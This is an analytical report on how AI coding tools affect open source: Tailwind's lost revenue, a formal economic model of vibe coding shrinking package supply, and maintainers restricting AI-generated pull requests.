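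The timing of the decline doesn't show whether market saturation or AI caused it, because Wathan places the peak in sales, the saturation of the market and the arrival of ChatGPT all around the beginning of 2023. The steadiness of the decline doesn't show the cause either. A constant loss of $15,000 a month is a growing share of a shrinking income, which would fit a saturated market, an AI assistant that more developers adopted every year, or both.

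### Stack Overflow

Nobody seems to have compared Tailwind's traffic with that of a similar site unaffected by AI. In 2024 Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues made this kind of comparison for Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers. They compared it with Russian and Chinese counterparts, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was then much less useful. If people everywhere had become less inclined to post questions, activity should have fallen on all of these sites. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25% relative to the others.

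This is better evidence than Wathan's figures because the comparison sites approximate what would have happened without ChatGPT. Some Russian and Chinese programmers got access anyway, but that would make the estimate too low. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also found that experienced and inexperienced users cut back by similar amounts and that post quality did not noticeably change. So people were not just taking their simplest or most repetitive questions elsewhere.

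The decline went much further. In his interview with Tighten, Wathan mentioned a widely seen chart on which Stack Overflow's traffic had fallen to about its launch-day level. AI can't be blamed for the entire fall, because activity was shrinking before ChatGPT and the 2024 estimate covers only the first six months. But if a fairly weak chatbot could cut activity by a quarter that quickly, it is easy to believe that much better assistants, over three years, caused most of the 40% fall in Tailwind's traffic. Without them, a tripling in use should have increased traffic.

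Evidence from Stack Overflow doesn't explain why the remaining visitors to Tailwind's site spent less. AI, free rivals and saturation are all possible causes of that part of the loss, and Wathan's account doesn't separate their effects.

### Companies that sell something else

Most companies built on open source report a different experience. The Linux Foundation's *The State of Commercial Open Source 2026* (November 2026) presents a survey of 225 founders and enterprise leaders, conducted with the investment firm Serena. In the survey, 72% said AI had a net positive effect on their company, and 8%, about 18 people, said it had a net negative one. When asked what set them apart from competitors, 57% named brand and trust, which ranked above their code.

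Respondents to the Linux Foundation's *2026 COSS Survey* (2026) are not typical of open source. The survey invited leaders of companies that commercialise an open-source project, and asked those with several projects to answer for the most important one. This excluded volunteers with no company and most of the small packages that other programs depend on. Founders whose companies had already closed were also unlikely to respond. Many companies in this field are far better funded than Tailwind Labs, which never took outside investment. The Linux Foundation's *The State of Commercial Open Source 2025* (2025) counted $26.4 billion raised in 211 deals in 2024, an average of $125 million each.

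The sponsors included Amazon's cloud division, AWS, which sells hosting for open-source programs, and the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. Serena invests in technology companies. All of them have reason to welcome a favorable result, though that doesn't make the answers false. A bigger problem is that "net positive" can mean several things. A founder whose engineers now work faster might say yes even if fewer customers were finding the company. Wathan could have reported a similar benefit himself. He has described asking a coding agent for new Tailwind features from his phone and getting a finished pull request, including tests, about ten minutes later.

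Even so, the survey is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI is ruining open-source companies in general. Much of the difference probably depends on what a company sells. If an agent picks an open-source database for a new program, the database still has to run somewhere, and the company behind it can charge for hosting whether or not anyone has read the manual, so more programs mean more paying customers. Generated code doesn't replace support contracts either. Companies that sell hosting or support may lose some customers who used to find them through their documentation, but their salespeople can approach large customers directly.

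Tailwind Labs found its customers through documentation that fewer people were reading, and it sold them code that an AI assistant could write. A company with only one of these weaknesses should do better. For instance, one that advertises a hosting service in its documentation might attract fewer new customers but could expect to keep its existing ones.

### One business model among several

Chad Whitacre (2026), in *Fueling Open Source with Vibes & Money*, objects to treating cases like this as a crisis of open source. He agrees that "you can't upsell agents in the docs" and that the harm to Tailwind's staff was real, but he argues that open source is a way for communities to develop software and was never a business model. On his account, Tailwind Labs ran a business alongside the framework and used the profits to subsidise it, so the failure of that business is the loss of one subsidy.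 As evidence that open source itself is thriving, he points to OpenClaw, a vibe-coded project that became the 14th most popular on GitHub within three months.

He is right about the distinction, and later events support him: the framework's licence never changed, its use kept growing, and another company took over the cost of maintaining it. OpenClaw is weaker evidence because its ranking is based on stars, which show interest in a project but little about who will be fixing it in five years. Tailwind was also very popular when Wathan warned that it could become "unmaintained abandonware".

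The rescue also owed a lot to Tailwind's fame. Wathan's complaint was widely read by programmers, and Shopify had its own products to protect. If a library with a few thousand users loses its small consulting income without publicity, Google and Vercel are unlikely to be sponsoring it two days later. Losing a subsidy matters more to projects that have no obvious replacement for it.

### Use without engagement

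The third of the five assumptions was that use brings engagement and engagement brings reward. At Tailwind, use clearly brings less engagement than it once did. If use tripled while visits fell by 40%, visits per unit of use fell by about 80%. Given the Stack Overflow estimate, AI is the most likely main reason. The estimate also gives reason to expect the same wherever an AI assistant can answer the questions that used to send people to a project's website.

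The second link also weakened, since each remaining visit earned less, but this part of the assumption depended on what Tailwind Labs chose to sell and how it charged. Companies that charge for hosting or support can do well from users they have no contact with. The assumption therefore now fails mainly for projects that need people to visit directly, whether to buy an add-on, offer the maintainer consulting work or notice who wrote the code. Whitacre notes that Koren and colleagues were finishing a paper on such projects just as Tailwind's troubles became public. They model what happens to the supply of open-source software if most maintainers depend on these visits.

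## A formal model in which AI use shrinks open source

*Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*, a January 2026 paper by Koren and colleagues, models two effects of vibe coding. Vibe coding means building software by instructing an AI, often without reading the code or knowing which packages it uses. Agents make existing packages easier to build on, so new software costs less to develop. But users also have less direct contact with maintainers, so each user brings a maintainer less reputation, work or income. With the numbers Koren and colleagues choose, the second effect is much larger.

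### How many packages developers share

The model starts without AI. A fixed number of users each choose one package from those that developers have shared. Better packages attract more users, but users' needs differ, so they don't all choose the best one. A package's share of users is proportional to *q*^σ, where *q* is its quality and σ (sigma) measures how readily users switch to a better alternative. Koren and colleagues set σ at 1.5, so a package twice as good as another attracts about 2.8 times as many users.

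A developer first pays a cost Φ (phi) to design, write and test a project, and only then learns its quality, which is random. Quality follows a Pareto distribution, so the chance that it exceeds any level *x* of 1 or more is *x*^(−γ). With γ (gamma) at 3, one project in eight exceeds a quality of 2 and one in a thousand exceeds 10. Real projects are also very unequal. Of about 125 million projects on GitHub, only about 10 million had ever received a star.

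The developer then decides whether to share the project. Sharing has a fixed cost, τ (tau), which covers packaging, documentation and ongoing maintenance. Each user brings the developer a reward with an average value of π (pi), made up of reputation, job offers, consulting work and sales. Developers share a project only if its total reward is at least τ, so projects below some minimum quality, *q*₀, stay private.

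The number of shared packages, *m*ₛ, follows from this rule. A package of the minimum quality just covers its sharing cost, so it earns τ. Under a Pareto distribution, the average shared package has γ/(γ − σ) times as many users as one at the minimum, wherever the minimum lies. Koren and colleagues write this constant as Λ^σ (lambda to the power of sigma), and with their values it equals 2, so the average package earns 2τ. If we count all users together as 1, all packages together earn π. Dividing the total by the average gives

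*m*ₛ = π / (τ × Λ^σ) = π / 2τ

Suppose users bring rewards worth $1 million in total and sharing a package costs $5,000. The average package earns $10,000, so developers share 100 packages.

The number of projects they start, *m*, also depends on the cost of writing. Developers keep starting projects until the expected reward, minus the cost of sharing, is no higher than the writing cost, Φ. Economists call this free entry. In the example, sharing 100 packages costs $500,000, which leaves $500,000 to cover writing. If writing costs $1,000 per project, developers start 500 and share one in five. If agents halve the writing cost, developers start 1,000 and share one in ten, which is still 100 packages.

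The formula for *m*ₛ doesn't include the cost of writing code. When writing gets cheaper, more projects compete for the same users, and the minimum quality rises until the number of shared packages returns to its original level. Users still gain, because the best 100 of 1,000 projects are about 26% better on average than the best 100 of 500. The increase in projects and the rise in minimum quality cancel exactly only if project quality follows a Pareto distribution. Still, the reasoning fits what happened with the Craft suite, where agents produced code far faster than they produced software ready for professional use.

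### Adding AI

Koren and colleagues add two features to this market. One is that programmers build new software out of existing software. The value of the whole collection of packages to a user is

*W* = *Q* × *u* × *m*ₛ^(1/σ)

where *Q* is the average quality of shared packages and *u* is how productive people are with them, which is 1 without AI. The last term is the value of choice, since a larger collection is more likely to contain something that fits. *W* is also the measure of user welfare. The cost of writing is then

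Φ = κ^(1−β) × *W*^(−β)

where κ (kappa) is the cost of labour and β (beta) is the weight of existing software in producing new software. With β at 1/3, a collection worth 10% more makes new software about 3% cheaper to write.

The other feature is a choice between two ways of using a package. A user can work with it directly, reading the documentation and perhaps noticing what else the developer offers, or have an AI do so. If ζ (zeta) is how productive the AI route is compared with the direct one, the share of use that goes through AI is

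*v* = ζ^θ / (1 + ζ^θ)

where θ (theta) measures how readily users switch between the two routes. When the routes are equally productive, half of all use goes through AI. With θ at 3, an AI route that is 33% more productive attracts 70%. Having both options raises *u* to (1 − *v*)^(−1/θ), which is 1.49 when 70% of use goes through AI.

| Symbol | What it measures | Value | Where the value comes from |
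|---|---|---:|---|
| β | Weight of existing software in making new software | 1/3 | Studies of software and labour in firms |
| γ | How quickly good projects become rare | 3 | Distribution of GitHub stars |
| σ | Switching between packages | 1.5 | Demand for video games |
| θ | Switching between direct and AI-mediated use | 3 | Experiments with coding assistants |
| *v* | Share of use that goes through AI | 0.7 | Chosen as an example |

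Some of these values have weak support. Nobody has estimated σ for open source, so Koren and colleagues borrow a figure for video games and treat it as an upper bound, reasoning that software packages are harder to swap than games. The value of γ fits only the most popular projects on GitHub, but using the pattern across all starred projects would raise the long-run welfare loss only from 36% to about 40%.

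### The short run and the long run

In the short run, developers write code with AI but users still deal with packages directly, so the reward π doesn't change. In the long run, users also switch to AI, and Koren and colleagues assume that π falls in proportion to direct use. If 70% of use goes through AI, π falls by 70%.

With the values in the table, and with every quantity measured relative to its level before AI, the long-run model reduces to three equations:

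*m*ₛ = π / τ

*W* = *u*^1.125 × π^0.75 × τ^(−0.375)

*m* = π × *W*^(1/3)

The third equation is the free-entry condition again. Developers start more projects when users bring them more reward, or when a better collection makes software easier to write. The second equation comes from substituting the other two into the definition of *W*. Setting π to 0.3, τ to 1 and *u* to 1.49 gives the long-run results.

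| Before AI = 100 | Projects started | Shared packages | Average quality | User welfare |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Short run | 116 | 100 | 105 | 105 |
| Long run | 26 | 30 | 95 | 64 |

In the short run, AI makes code easier to write, so entry rises by 16% and only the better projects get shared. In the long run, entry falls by 74%, the number of shared packages by 70% and user welfare by 36%. Most of the welfare loss comes from reduced choice. AI makes each package 49% more productive to use, but having fewer packages cuts the value of choice by 55%, and average quality falls by 5%. Together, these changes leave welfare at 64% of its original level (1.49 × 0.45 × 0.95 ≈ 0.64).

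Unlike the loss of packages, the loss of welfare depends on σ and θ. Users lose only if θ is larger than σ, which Koren and colleagues assume because two ways of using the same package should be closer substitutes than two different packages. Welfare would fall by 20% if θ were 2 instead of 3, and by 43% if it were 4. With 70% fewer packages, users are better off only if AI makes them more than 2.2 times as productive with the packages that remain. The experiments behind θ found gains of 26% to 56%, but they tested assistants from 2025 or earlier. Today's agents may well have a larger effect, which would make the calibration too pessimistic.

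The 70% share is also an example, not a measurement. *Agentic Much?* (2026) found traces of coding agents in 22% to 29% of 128,018 GitHub projects in February 2026, and their use was still growing. That range could overestimate *v*, because developers on a project that uses agents for some tasks may still read documentation, or underestimate it, because other projects use agents without leaving a trace. If *v* were 25%, the model would give 25% fewer packages and 10% less welfare.

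### How much reward has to survive

Koren and colleagues also calculate how far the reward per user, π, can fall before developers start fewer projects. The equations above combine to give entry as π^1.25 × *u*^0.375. At 70% AI-mediated use, the second factor is 1.16, so entry stays at its old level if π^1.25 is 1/1.16, or π is about 0.89. The reward per user can therefore fall by only about 11% before the loss outweighs the 12% saving on writing costs and entry declines.

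To see what this means for a maintainer's income, they divide the reward into two parts. A share α (alpha) comes from sources that don't depend on how users reach a package, such as grants and enterprise contracts. The rest depends on use, and an AI-mediated user brings in less of it than a direct user, by a proportion ρ (rho). The reward relative to its old level is then

π = 1 − (1 − α) × ρ × *v*

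When *v* is 0.7, the loss stays below 11% only if (1 − α) × ρ is at most 0.16. If AI-mediated users bring in nothing (ρ = 1), at least 84% of the reward must come from sources that don't depend on usage. If there are no such sources (α = 0), each AI-mediated user must bring in at least 84% as much as a direct user.

Both thresholds concern the number of projects that developers start, which affects users only indirectly. Near the end of the paper, Koren and colleagues give a much looser condition for quality, which declines when ρ exceeds σ/θ, or 0.5 with their values. An AI-mediated user would therefore have to bring in only half as much as a direct one to keep quality from falling. This condition is exact when the first few users switch. When 70% have switched, ρ can reach 0.65 before quality declines, so 35% as much is enough. User welfare has the same threshold because, in this model,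 it rises and falls with average quality as long as τ is constant.

The table applies the equations to several assumptions about income, all with 70% of use going through AI.

| Before AI = 100 | Reward per user | Projects started | Shared packages | User welfare |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AI-mediated users bring in nothing | 30 | 26 | 30 | 64 |
| They bring in 35% as much as direct users | 55 | 55 | 55 | 100 |
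| They bring in 50% as much | 65 | 68 | 65 | 114 |
| They bring in 84% as much | 89 | 100 | 89 | 144 |

At the 84% threshold, users are 44% better off than before AI, even though there are 11% fewer shared packages. The threshold is therefore a poor guide to when users start to suffer. Keeping the number of shared packages at its old level, with τ unchanged, would require the reward not to fall at all.

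Koren and colleagues show that there are too few packages even without AI, because developers receive only part of the value they create. They put development costs at roughly a thousandth of what users gain. A policymaker might therefore want more packages than there were before AI, however well off users already are.

### What a user is worth to a maintainer

The main result depends on the assumption that reward is proportional to direct use. The blog post *Will “Vibe Coding” Kill Open Source?* objects that most maintainers earn nothing from their projects, and that the paid ones rely on corporate sponsors, support licences or grants, which have little to do with whether anyone reads the documentation. One reply is Koren's explanation on the podcast Practical AI that the reward doesn't have to be money and can be recognition, a better CV or the satisfaction of solving other people's problems.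 The blog post accepts that AI is reducing such recognition.

Koren's reply deals with the complaint about money, but he also said that developers are happier the more people use their work, which makes strict proportionality harder to defend. A developer who is proud of ten million downloads may be just as proud if agents did most of the downloading, and can list the figure on a CV either way. Some of the reward then survives the switch to AI. The table shows that if AI-mediated users were worth even half as much as direct users, welfare would rise by 14%. Sales of add-ons through a documentation site, as at Tailwind, fit the original assumption much better.

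The model also holds the number of users fixed, although AI lets many people build software who couldn't before. If AI tripled the number of users and 70% of all use went through AI, there would be 90% as many direct users as before, so the number of packages would fall by 10% instead of 70%. Tailwind's loss of visits falls between these two cases.

Koren and colleagues acknowledge that their model also leaves out enterprise software, and cite a market report in which large enterprises made up more than 69% of the open-source services market in 2022. If 69% of maintainers' rewards did not depend on usage, the number of packages would fall by 22% and users would be 31% better off. But the report measured who buys services, and much of what maintainers get from open source doesn't pass through that market. An average would also hide large differences between projects. A database with corporate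 support contracts might get nearly all its income from them, while a small date library gets none.

Whitacre also applies to the model his distinction between open source and the businesses that subsidise it, but he agrees with Koren and colleagues that maintainers need new sources of funding. He objects mainly to the title, which Koren defended on the podcast by saying that "it's not click bait if it's true". The paper's results are milder than its title in one respect, since nearly a third of the packages survive at 70% AI-mediated use, and open source disappears only if AI-mediated users bring in nothing and direct use approaches zero.

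Finally, each package in the model has a single developer. Koren and colleagues say that larger teams would soften the losses only slightly, but they don't show the calculation. Including teams in the model could also make the losses larger. *who cleans up after the vibe coding party*, a discussion of a Financial Times article on the forum Tildes, quotes the article's point that newcomers used to learn a project gradually, and some became trusted maintainers. Someone who has an agent work on the project may learn nothing about it. The project then loses some of its reward and also people who would have shared the work of maintaining it.

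### More downloads, but not more stars

The January paper did not directly test the model. Koren and colleagues released a version in February 2026 as a Centre for Economic Policy Research discussion paper, with the same abstract. Koren has since described an experiment for a new part of the paper, with preliminary results, on the podcast Practical AI.

The researchers wrote descriptions of what 100 popular websites do, including those of banks, car dealers and online shops, without naming any technology. They then asked seven AI models to build each site from scratch. The only technical instruction was to install packages through npm, the main registry for JavaScript. As soon as a model had installed its packages, the researchers stopped it and recorded its choices. Knowing each model's release date, they could compare its recommendations with each package's weekly npm downloads and with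 its new GitHub stars, a rough measure of human attention.

A package's downloads rose by 3 to 5 million a week for each additional website for which models recommended it. Stars didn't rise in the same way and often fell. The article quoted on Tildes mentions six models instead of seven, and says the extra downloads didn't bring the engagement that usually sustains maintainers.

This pattern appears in many packages besides Tailwind, and it supports the idea that AI-mediated use brings less engagement. It is weaker evidence that AI caused the pattern. AI models tend to recommend packages that were already doing well when their training data was collected, and those packages might have gained downloads anyway. A mature package may also collect fewer new stars because most interested developers have already starred it. Koren said the increase was about 3% to 5% of a typical package's weekly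 downloads, which implies that such a package gets around 100 million downloads a week. In the formal model, packages that popular are the last ones a developer would abandon.

The experiment doesn't measure whether developers share fewer packages, but the number of new packages has grown on both PyPI and crates.io since coding agents arrived. Neither version of the model predicts this growth, since the number of shared packages stays constant in the short run and falls in the long run. Demirer and colleagues also found that new apps have become more common without an increase in total use, which is consistent with more projects competing for the same users.

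One explanation for the growth is that maintainers haven't yet felt the loss of reward, or that the loss is smaller than Koren and colleagues assume. Another is that publishing a package now takes little effort but is weak evidence that anybody will keep it working. In the model, sharing includes ongoing maintenance, so a package that its author uploads and then neglects shouldn't count. Malo and colleagues recommend measuring continued use and maintenance instead of counting new projects, which would be a much better test of the model. A third possibility is that AI has made sharing itself easier.

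### The cost of sharing

Koren and colleagues keep the sharing cost τ constant when they introduce AI, even though *m*ₛ depends on it as much as on the reward. They also make a mistake about its effect. They write that entry rises when τ rises, because the gain in average quality outweighs the loss of packages. Their own formula for the percentage change in entry when τ rises by 1% is

(β/γ − β/σ) / (1 − β/γ)

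They assume that γ is larger than σ, so β/γ is smaller than β/σ and the result is negative. With their values it is −1/8, so doubling τ cuts the number of projects started by about 8%. A higher sharing cost does raise average quality, because developers share only their better projects. But users lose more from the reduced choice, and new software becomes more expensive to write. The mistake doesn't affect the main results, since τ is constant in all of them.

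Letting τ change makes a large difference. The next table uses the original assumption that AI-mediated users bring in nothing, again with 70% of use going through AI.

| Before AI = 100 | Projects started | Shared packages | Average quality | User welfare |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sharing cost falls by 70% | 30 | 100 | 67 | 100 |
| Sharing cost falls by 50% | 28 | 60 | 78 | 83 |
| Sharing cost unchanged | 26 | 30 | 95 | 64 |
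| Sharing cost doubles | 24 | 15 | 116 | 49 |

If τ fell by 70%, matching the fall in reward, there would be as many shared packages as before. They would be worse on average, because developers would start far fewer projects and share a larger proportion of them. But AI would also make each package easier to use, and with the chosen values this would happen to leave users exactly as well off as before. If τ doubled instead, the number of packages would fall by 85% and users would lose about half their welfare.

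Koren expects sharing to get cheaper. On Practical AI, he said that AI reduces the chores of choosing a licence, uploading the code and writing documentation. Agents can do most of this work in minutes, but a developer does most of it only once. If these chores account for $1,000 of the $5,000 sharing cost in the earlier example, making them free would lower τ by only 20%. For τ to fall by 70%, ongoing maintenance would also have to cost less than half as much as before.

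Part of that maintenance cost grows with the number of users rather than being fixed. Suppose each user brings a reward of $1 and takes 40 cents' worth of the maintainer's time, leaving 60 cents. With 70% of use going through AI, the reward falls to 30 cents per user. If AI-mediated users also stop asking for help, the cost falls to 12 cents and the maintainer keeps 18 cents, again a 70% loss. But if their agents send enough requests to keep the cost at 40 cents, the maintainer loses 10 cents per user and has no reason to share anything. The size of the loss therefore depends heavily on whether less engagement also means less work.

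### Does AI make maintenance cheaper?

Some evidence suggests that AI helps maintainers, at least those who choose to use it. Bleasel argues that it is speeding up their work. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) compared open-source projects before and after they adopted AI and found no sign of a broad decline in code quality. The number of issues labelled as bugs hardly changed, although fixes made up a larger share of commits. The study doesn't show a lasting increase in output either. Commits rose briefly after adoption and then declined, and the average number of source-code commits fell from 13.4 to 4.7 a month. Many projects slow down as they mature, so AI may not have caused the decline, but there is no sign that it kept these projects active.

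Other evidence concerns code that outsiders submit, which maintainers can't opt out of receiving. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026), which draws partly on interviews with 11 maintainers, argues that generative AI has made code take less effort to produce and more to evaluate. Reviews also took longer at the companies that Chen and Stratton studied. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, says in *who cleans up after the vibe coding party* that AI systems are much better at finding problems than at fixing them. If so, they could add problems to a maintainer's list faster than they remove them.

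In *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, Tunc (2026) studied GitHub's 2025 introduction of an automated reviewer, Copilot Reviewer. Tunc concludes that the tool made reviewing more efficient but added to the total burden because it encouraged more submissions. Projects that adopted it first had a sharp increase in pull requests and more review work. Over time, people contributed less, but the increase in pull requests from bots persisted. Maintainers handled human pull requests more efficiently than before, while those from bots took longer to review and merge.

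This explains how maintainers can report that AI saves them time on each task while maintenance as a whole takes more time. Suppose a project receives 100 pull requests a month and each takes half an hour to judge, for a total of 50 hours. If an AI reviewer cuts the time per pull request to 20 minutes but the number of pull requests doubles, the total rises to 67 hours. For the total to fall 70% below the original 50 hours, the maintainer would have to judge each of the 200 pull requests in four and a half minutes.

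## Ghostty, tldraw and GitHub's limits: too many pull requests to review

A maintainer who can't cut each review to a few minutes can try to receive fewer pull requests. In January 2026 the terminal project Ghostty restricted AI-written contributions, and the drawing-tool project tldraw announced that it would automatically close every pull request from an outsider. A month later GitHub, which hosts both projects, began letting any project limit who may open pull requests.

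### Two projects restrict outsiders

Ghostty is a terminal, a window in which programmers type commands. Its creator, Mitchell Hashimoto, at first only required contributors to say when they had used AI. Within weeks, according to SpecStory's *Mitchell Hashimoto on the AI-Assisted Future of Open Source*, about half of all pull requests included such a disclosure. Hashimoto tightened the rules on 22 January 2026 in *Updated AI usage policy for contributions*. Outsiders may now send AI-written code only for bug reports or requests that the maintainers have already accepted. The maintainers close any other AI-written pull request at once and ban people who send bad AI-written work.

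Hashimoto's reason was that agents had removed the "natural effort-based backpressure" that used to limit careless contributions. He roughly estimated that the number of bad contributions had grown at least tenfold. Hashimoto wrote that many of Ghostty's maintainers use AI every day, although InfoQ's *AI "Vibe Coding" Threatens Open Source as Maintainers Face Crisis* describes the policy as a ban on AI-generated code. He also promised to keep helping beginners who put AI aside and did their own thinking. Under its contribution guide, Ghostty now asks first-time contributors to describe their planned change in their own words. Unless a maintainer then vouches for the contributor, the project automatically closes their pull requests.

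tldraw is a whiteboard program that developers can build into their own products. Its code is public, though its licence is more restrictive than an open-source one. Its founder, Steve Ruiz (2026), in *Stay away from my trash!*, explained on 17 January why he had decided to turn outsiders' code away. The pull requests looked good and passed the automated tests, and his team had begun accepting some of them. Then he noticed that the authors ignored the project's instructions, abandoned large changes because they hadn't signed a required agreement, and had sent dozens of pull requests to dozens of other projects.

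Some of the strangest pull requests were partly Ruiz's own fault. He had set up a command that let an agent turn a hasty note into a full bug report, and if the note was too vague, the agent sometimes described a bug that didn't exist. Nobody would have spent a day on one of his old one-line notes, but these reports looked professional, so outsiders' agents wrote fixes for the imaginary bugs. Nobody checked whether the reports made sense first. Ruiz could have, but the outsiders didn't know the project well enough.

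He concluded that the value of outside code was "probably less than zero". Years earlier, he had contributed new arrowheads to another drawing program, Excalidraw. Its maintainers closed his initial pull request and asked him to discuss the problem first, and most of the work turned out to be deciding how users should choose an arrowhead. He thinks that discussion would still be necessary with today's agents, but it would hardly matter who wrote the code afterwards. So tldraw still welcomes bug reports and ideas from outsiders, but its own team writes the code.

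### When review pays

Outside code can have negative value even when some of it is good. Suppose a review takes 30 minutes, and a good change saves the maintainer 120 minutes of work. If *p* is the share of submissions that are good, the average gain from reviewing one is 120*p* − 30 minutes. Reviewing submissions saves time overall only if *p* is more than 30/120, or 25%.

If the maintainer also has an agent and could make the same change in 40 minutes, a good submission saves only those 40 minutes. Since each review takes 30 minutes, reviewing saves time overall only if more than 30/40, or 75%, of submissions are good. If half are good, ten reviews take five hours and save the maintainer ten hours of work without an agent, but only three hours and 20 minutes with one.

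AI-written code therefore hurts maintainers in two ways. Hashimoto complained that the share of good submissions falls because people can now contribute with little effort. Ruiz added that outsiders' code is no longer worth much, so a maintainer needs a larger share of good submissions for reviewing to be worthwhile.

The rise from 25% to 75% assumes that agents speed up writing but not review, which may be too pessimistic. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a Linux Foundation survey of 234 open-source contributors and maintainers. Respondents who use AI estimated that it cuts the time they spend writing code by about half and the time they spend reviewing it by over 40%. If writing time fell from 120 minutes to 60 and review time from 30 to 18, the threshold would rise only to 30%. But respondents were estimating their own speed, and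 about one in five developers said AI slows them down on the most complex tasks.

The threshold also depends on how quickly a maintainer can recognise a bad submission. If that takes *t* minutes, a good change saves *s* minutes and a full review still takes 30, review pays when

*p* > *t* / (*s* − 30 + *t*)

| Time to recognise a bad submission | Share that must be good if each saves 120 minutes | Share that must be good if each saves 40 minutes |
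|---|---:|---:|
| 30 minutes | 25% | 75% |
| 10 minutes | 10% | 50% |
| 2 minutes | 2% | 17% |

Even when its maintainers have agents of their own, a project can withstand a lot of obvious junk, but submissions like those Ruiz described, which look right and pass the tests, do much more damage. Sam Saffron, who works on the forum software Discourse, suggested a remedy in *Your vibe coded slop PR is not welcome* (October 2025). He asks contributors to separate prototypes, which demonstrate an idea, from code they have read line by line and will vouch for, and to share prototypes as links or videos, never as pull requests. He advises maintainers to limit the time they spend on a first look at a large change and to close disguised prototypes without guilt. Honest labels would bring *t* close to zero, but the people who cause the most trouble are the least likely to use them.

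The calculation leaves out changes the maintainer would never have thought of, and contributors who come back. Both make outside code more valuable.

### How much of it is slop

Maintainers call these submissions AI slop, meaning AI-generated work that looks plausible but is low-quality. In *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, published in July 2026, Sadia Afroz and colleagues looked for its effects in more than 2 million pull requests and issues from 294 popular projects, covering 2023 to 2025. They fitted a statistical model to the weekly pattern of 2023 and 2024, then extended it into 2025 to estimate what would have happened if AI-assisted contributions had not taken off that year. The table compares what happened with that estimate.

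| 2025, relative to the estimate | All contributors | One-time contributors |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pull requests | +6.80% | +5.84% |
| Share of pull requests merged | −1.06% | −18.18% |

Merging a pull request means accepting its changes into the official version. The 18.18% fall is relative and equals about nine percentage points, which implies that projects merged roughly 41% of one-time contributors' pull requests instead of 50%. Since these contributors also sent slightly more pull requests, projects accepted about 13% fewer from them than the model predicted.

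One-time contributors, however, sent only about 25 more pull requests a week across all 294 projects, or one more per project every 12 weeks. Regular contributors sent nearly 500 more a week, and projects merged those only a little less often than expected. So through 2025, the typical project in this sample had more of a problem with the quality of strangers' pull requests, or with its own trust in strangers, than with the number of pull requests they sent.

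The study can't distinguish between those two explanations. Afroz and colleagues did not observe who used AI, so merge rates could have fallen partly because maintainers grew suspicious of newcomers. Unlike the Stack Overflow study, theirs had no comparison group, so anything else that changed in 2025 would appear as an effect of AI. As a check, they tested their model as if the change had come in January 2024. There was no effect on pull requests, as expected, but there was one on issues, so the results for issues are less reliable. The projects also came from a directory of tasks for beginners, and other projects may attract fewer one-time contributors.

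In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) searched 10,000 popular projects for pull requests that maintainers had marked as slop, in the title or with a label. They found 1,786 in 76 projects. There were 13 in September 2025, 62 in January 2026 and a peak of 342 in May. The number hardly fell after that, with 327 in June and 335 in July, the last months in the study.

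Two projects, the AI library Transformers and the Python package Click, account for 42% of the total. Half of the 76 projects had fewer than five such pull requests in two years. Many maintainers close bad submissions without calling them slop, so these counts are a minimum. The rise could partly reflect the growing popularity of the word "slop".

Most of the marked pull requests were easy to deal with. Half changed no more than 37 lines, and maintainers closed the typical one within about six hours. Projects merged fewer than 1% of them, but this is weak evidence about AI-written code in general, because people rarely apply such a label to work they intend to accept. Maintainers gave no reason for their decision on 439 of them, and for 117 they said only that the code looked AI-generated. Only 14% of the contributors had disclosed their use of AI from the start, and 4% objected to the decision.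 Some of those objections may have been justified. *When the Human Disappears* (Wasser, 2026) describes a discussion among 15 maintainers at the EuroPython conference. One of them had taken a contributor for an agent, then learned that a person had written the code the night before.

Respondents to the Linux Foundation survey estimated that about one in four pull requests were low-quality or AI-generated, rising to close to one in three on projects with more than 50 contributors. Zorz notes that these large projects also reported the fastest growth in submissions, and that their maintainers worry more about burnout than about the code. The estimates come from memory, and "low-quality or AI-generated" includes good AI-written code. Even if all of these pull requests were bad, up to three-quarters of the total could still be good, which would make review clearly worthwhile at the 25% threshold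 and barely worthwhile at the 75% one. On large projects, at most about two-thirds would be good, which is below the 75% threshold.

### What GitHub's limits can stop

On 13 February 2026, GitHub (2026) let projects switch off pull requests or accept them only from collaborators, the people who already have permission to change the code. On 17 June it added a milder option, which lets projects cap the number of pull requests each outsider may have open at once. Projects can exempt people they trust, and drafts don't count. On 29 June GitHub also let projects restrict new issues to collaborators. On 6 August it announced, in *Set pull request limits at the organization level*, that an organisation could apply the same pull request cap to all its projects.

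Ashley Wolf, who directs GitHub's open-source programs, gave the company's reasons in *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source*. When programmers sent changes to mailing lists, they had to learn a project's customs, format the change correctly and explain why it mattered. This effort meant that most contributors had taken a real interest in the project, though it didn't guarantee good code. It also kept people out, and GitHub spent years making contribution easier. Wolf wrote that contributions now take less effort to create but no less effort to review.

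In a later post, *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*, she added that developers merge more than 90 million pull requests a month on GitHub, up from about 25 million in January 2023. This shows that people are producing more code, but it is poor evidence of a surge in low-quality pull requests, since somebody accepted each of these.

A cap on open pull requests restricts contributors who submit many at once without affecting someone who has a single fix to offer. If a project allows each contributor three, a careless pull request takes up one of those places until a maintainer closes it, leaving less room for better work. Nicholas Tindle of the AI project AutoGPT told GitHub that the cap had made his team want to review pull requests again. GitHub chose which maintainers to quote, so his experience may not be typical, but the effect is plausible for projects where a few people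 each open many pull requests.

A cap doesn't stop people who send one pull request to each of a hundred projects. The 1,786 pull requests that Raskin and colleagues found came from 1,074 authors, most of whom appear only once, so even a limit of one would have let more than half of the pull requests through. GitHub has said it is exploring controls that work across projects. It has also considered letting projects require a linked issue, but two-thirds of the pull requests marked as slop already had one. Ghostty's rule is stricter because a maintainer must accept the issue first.

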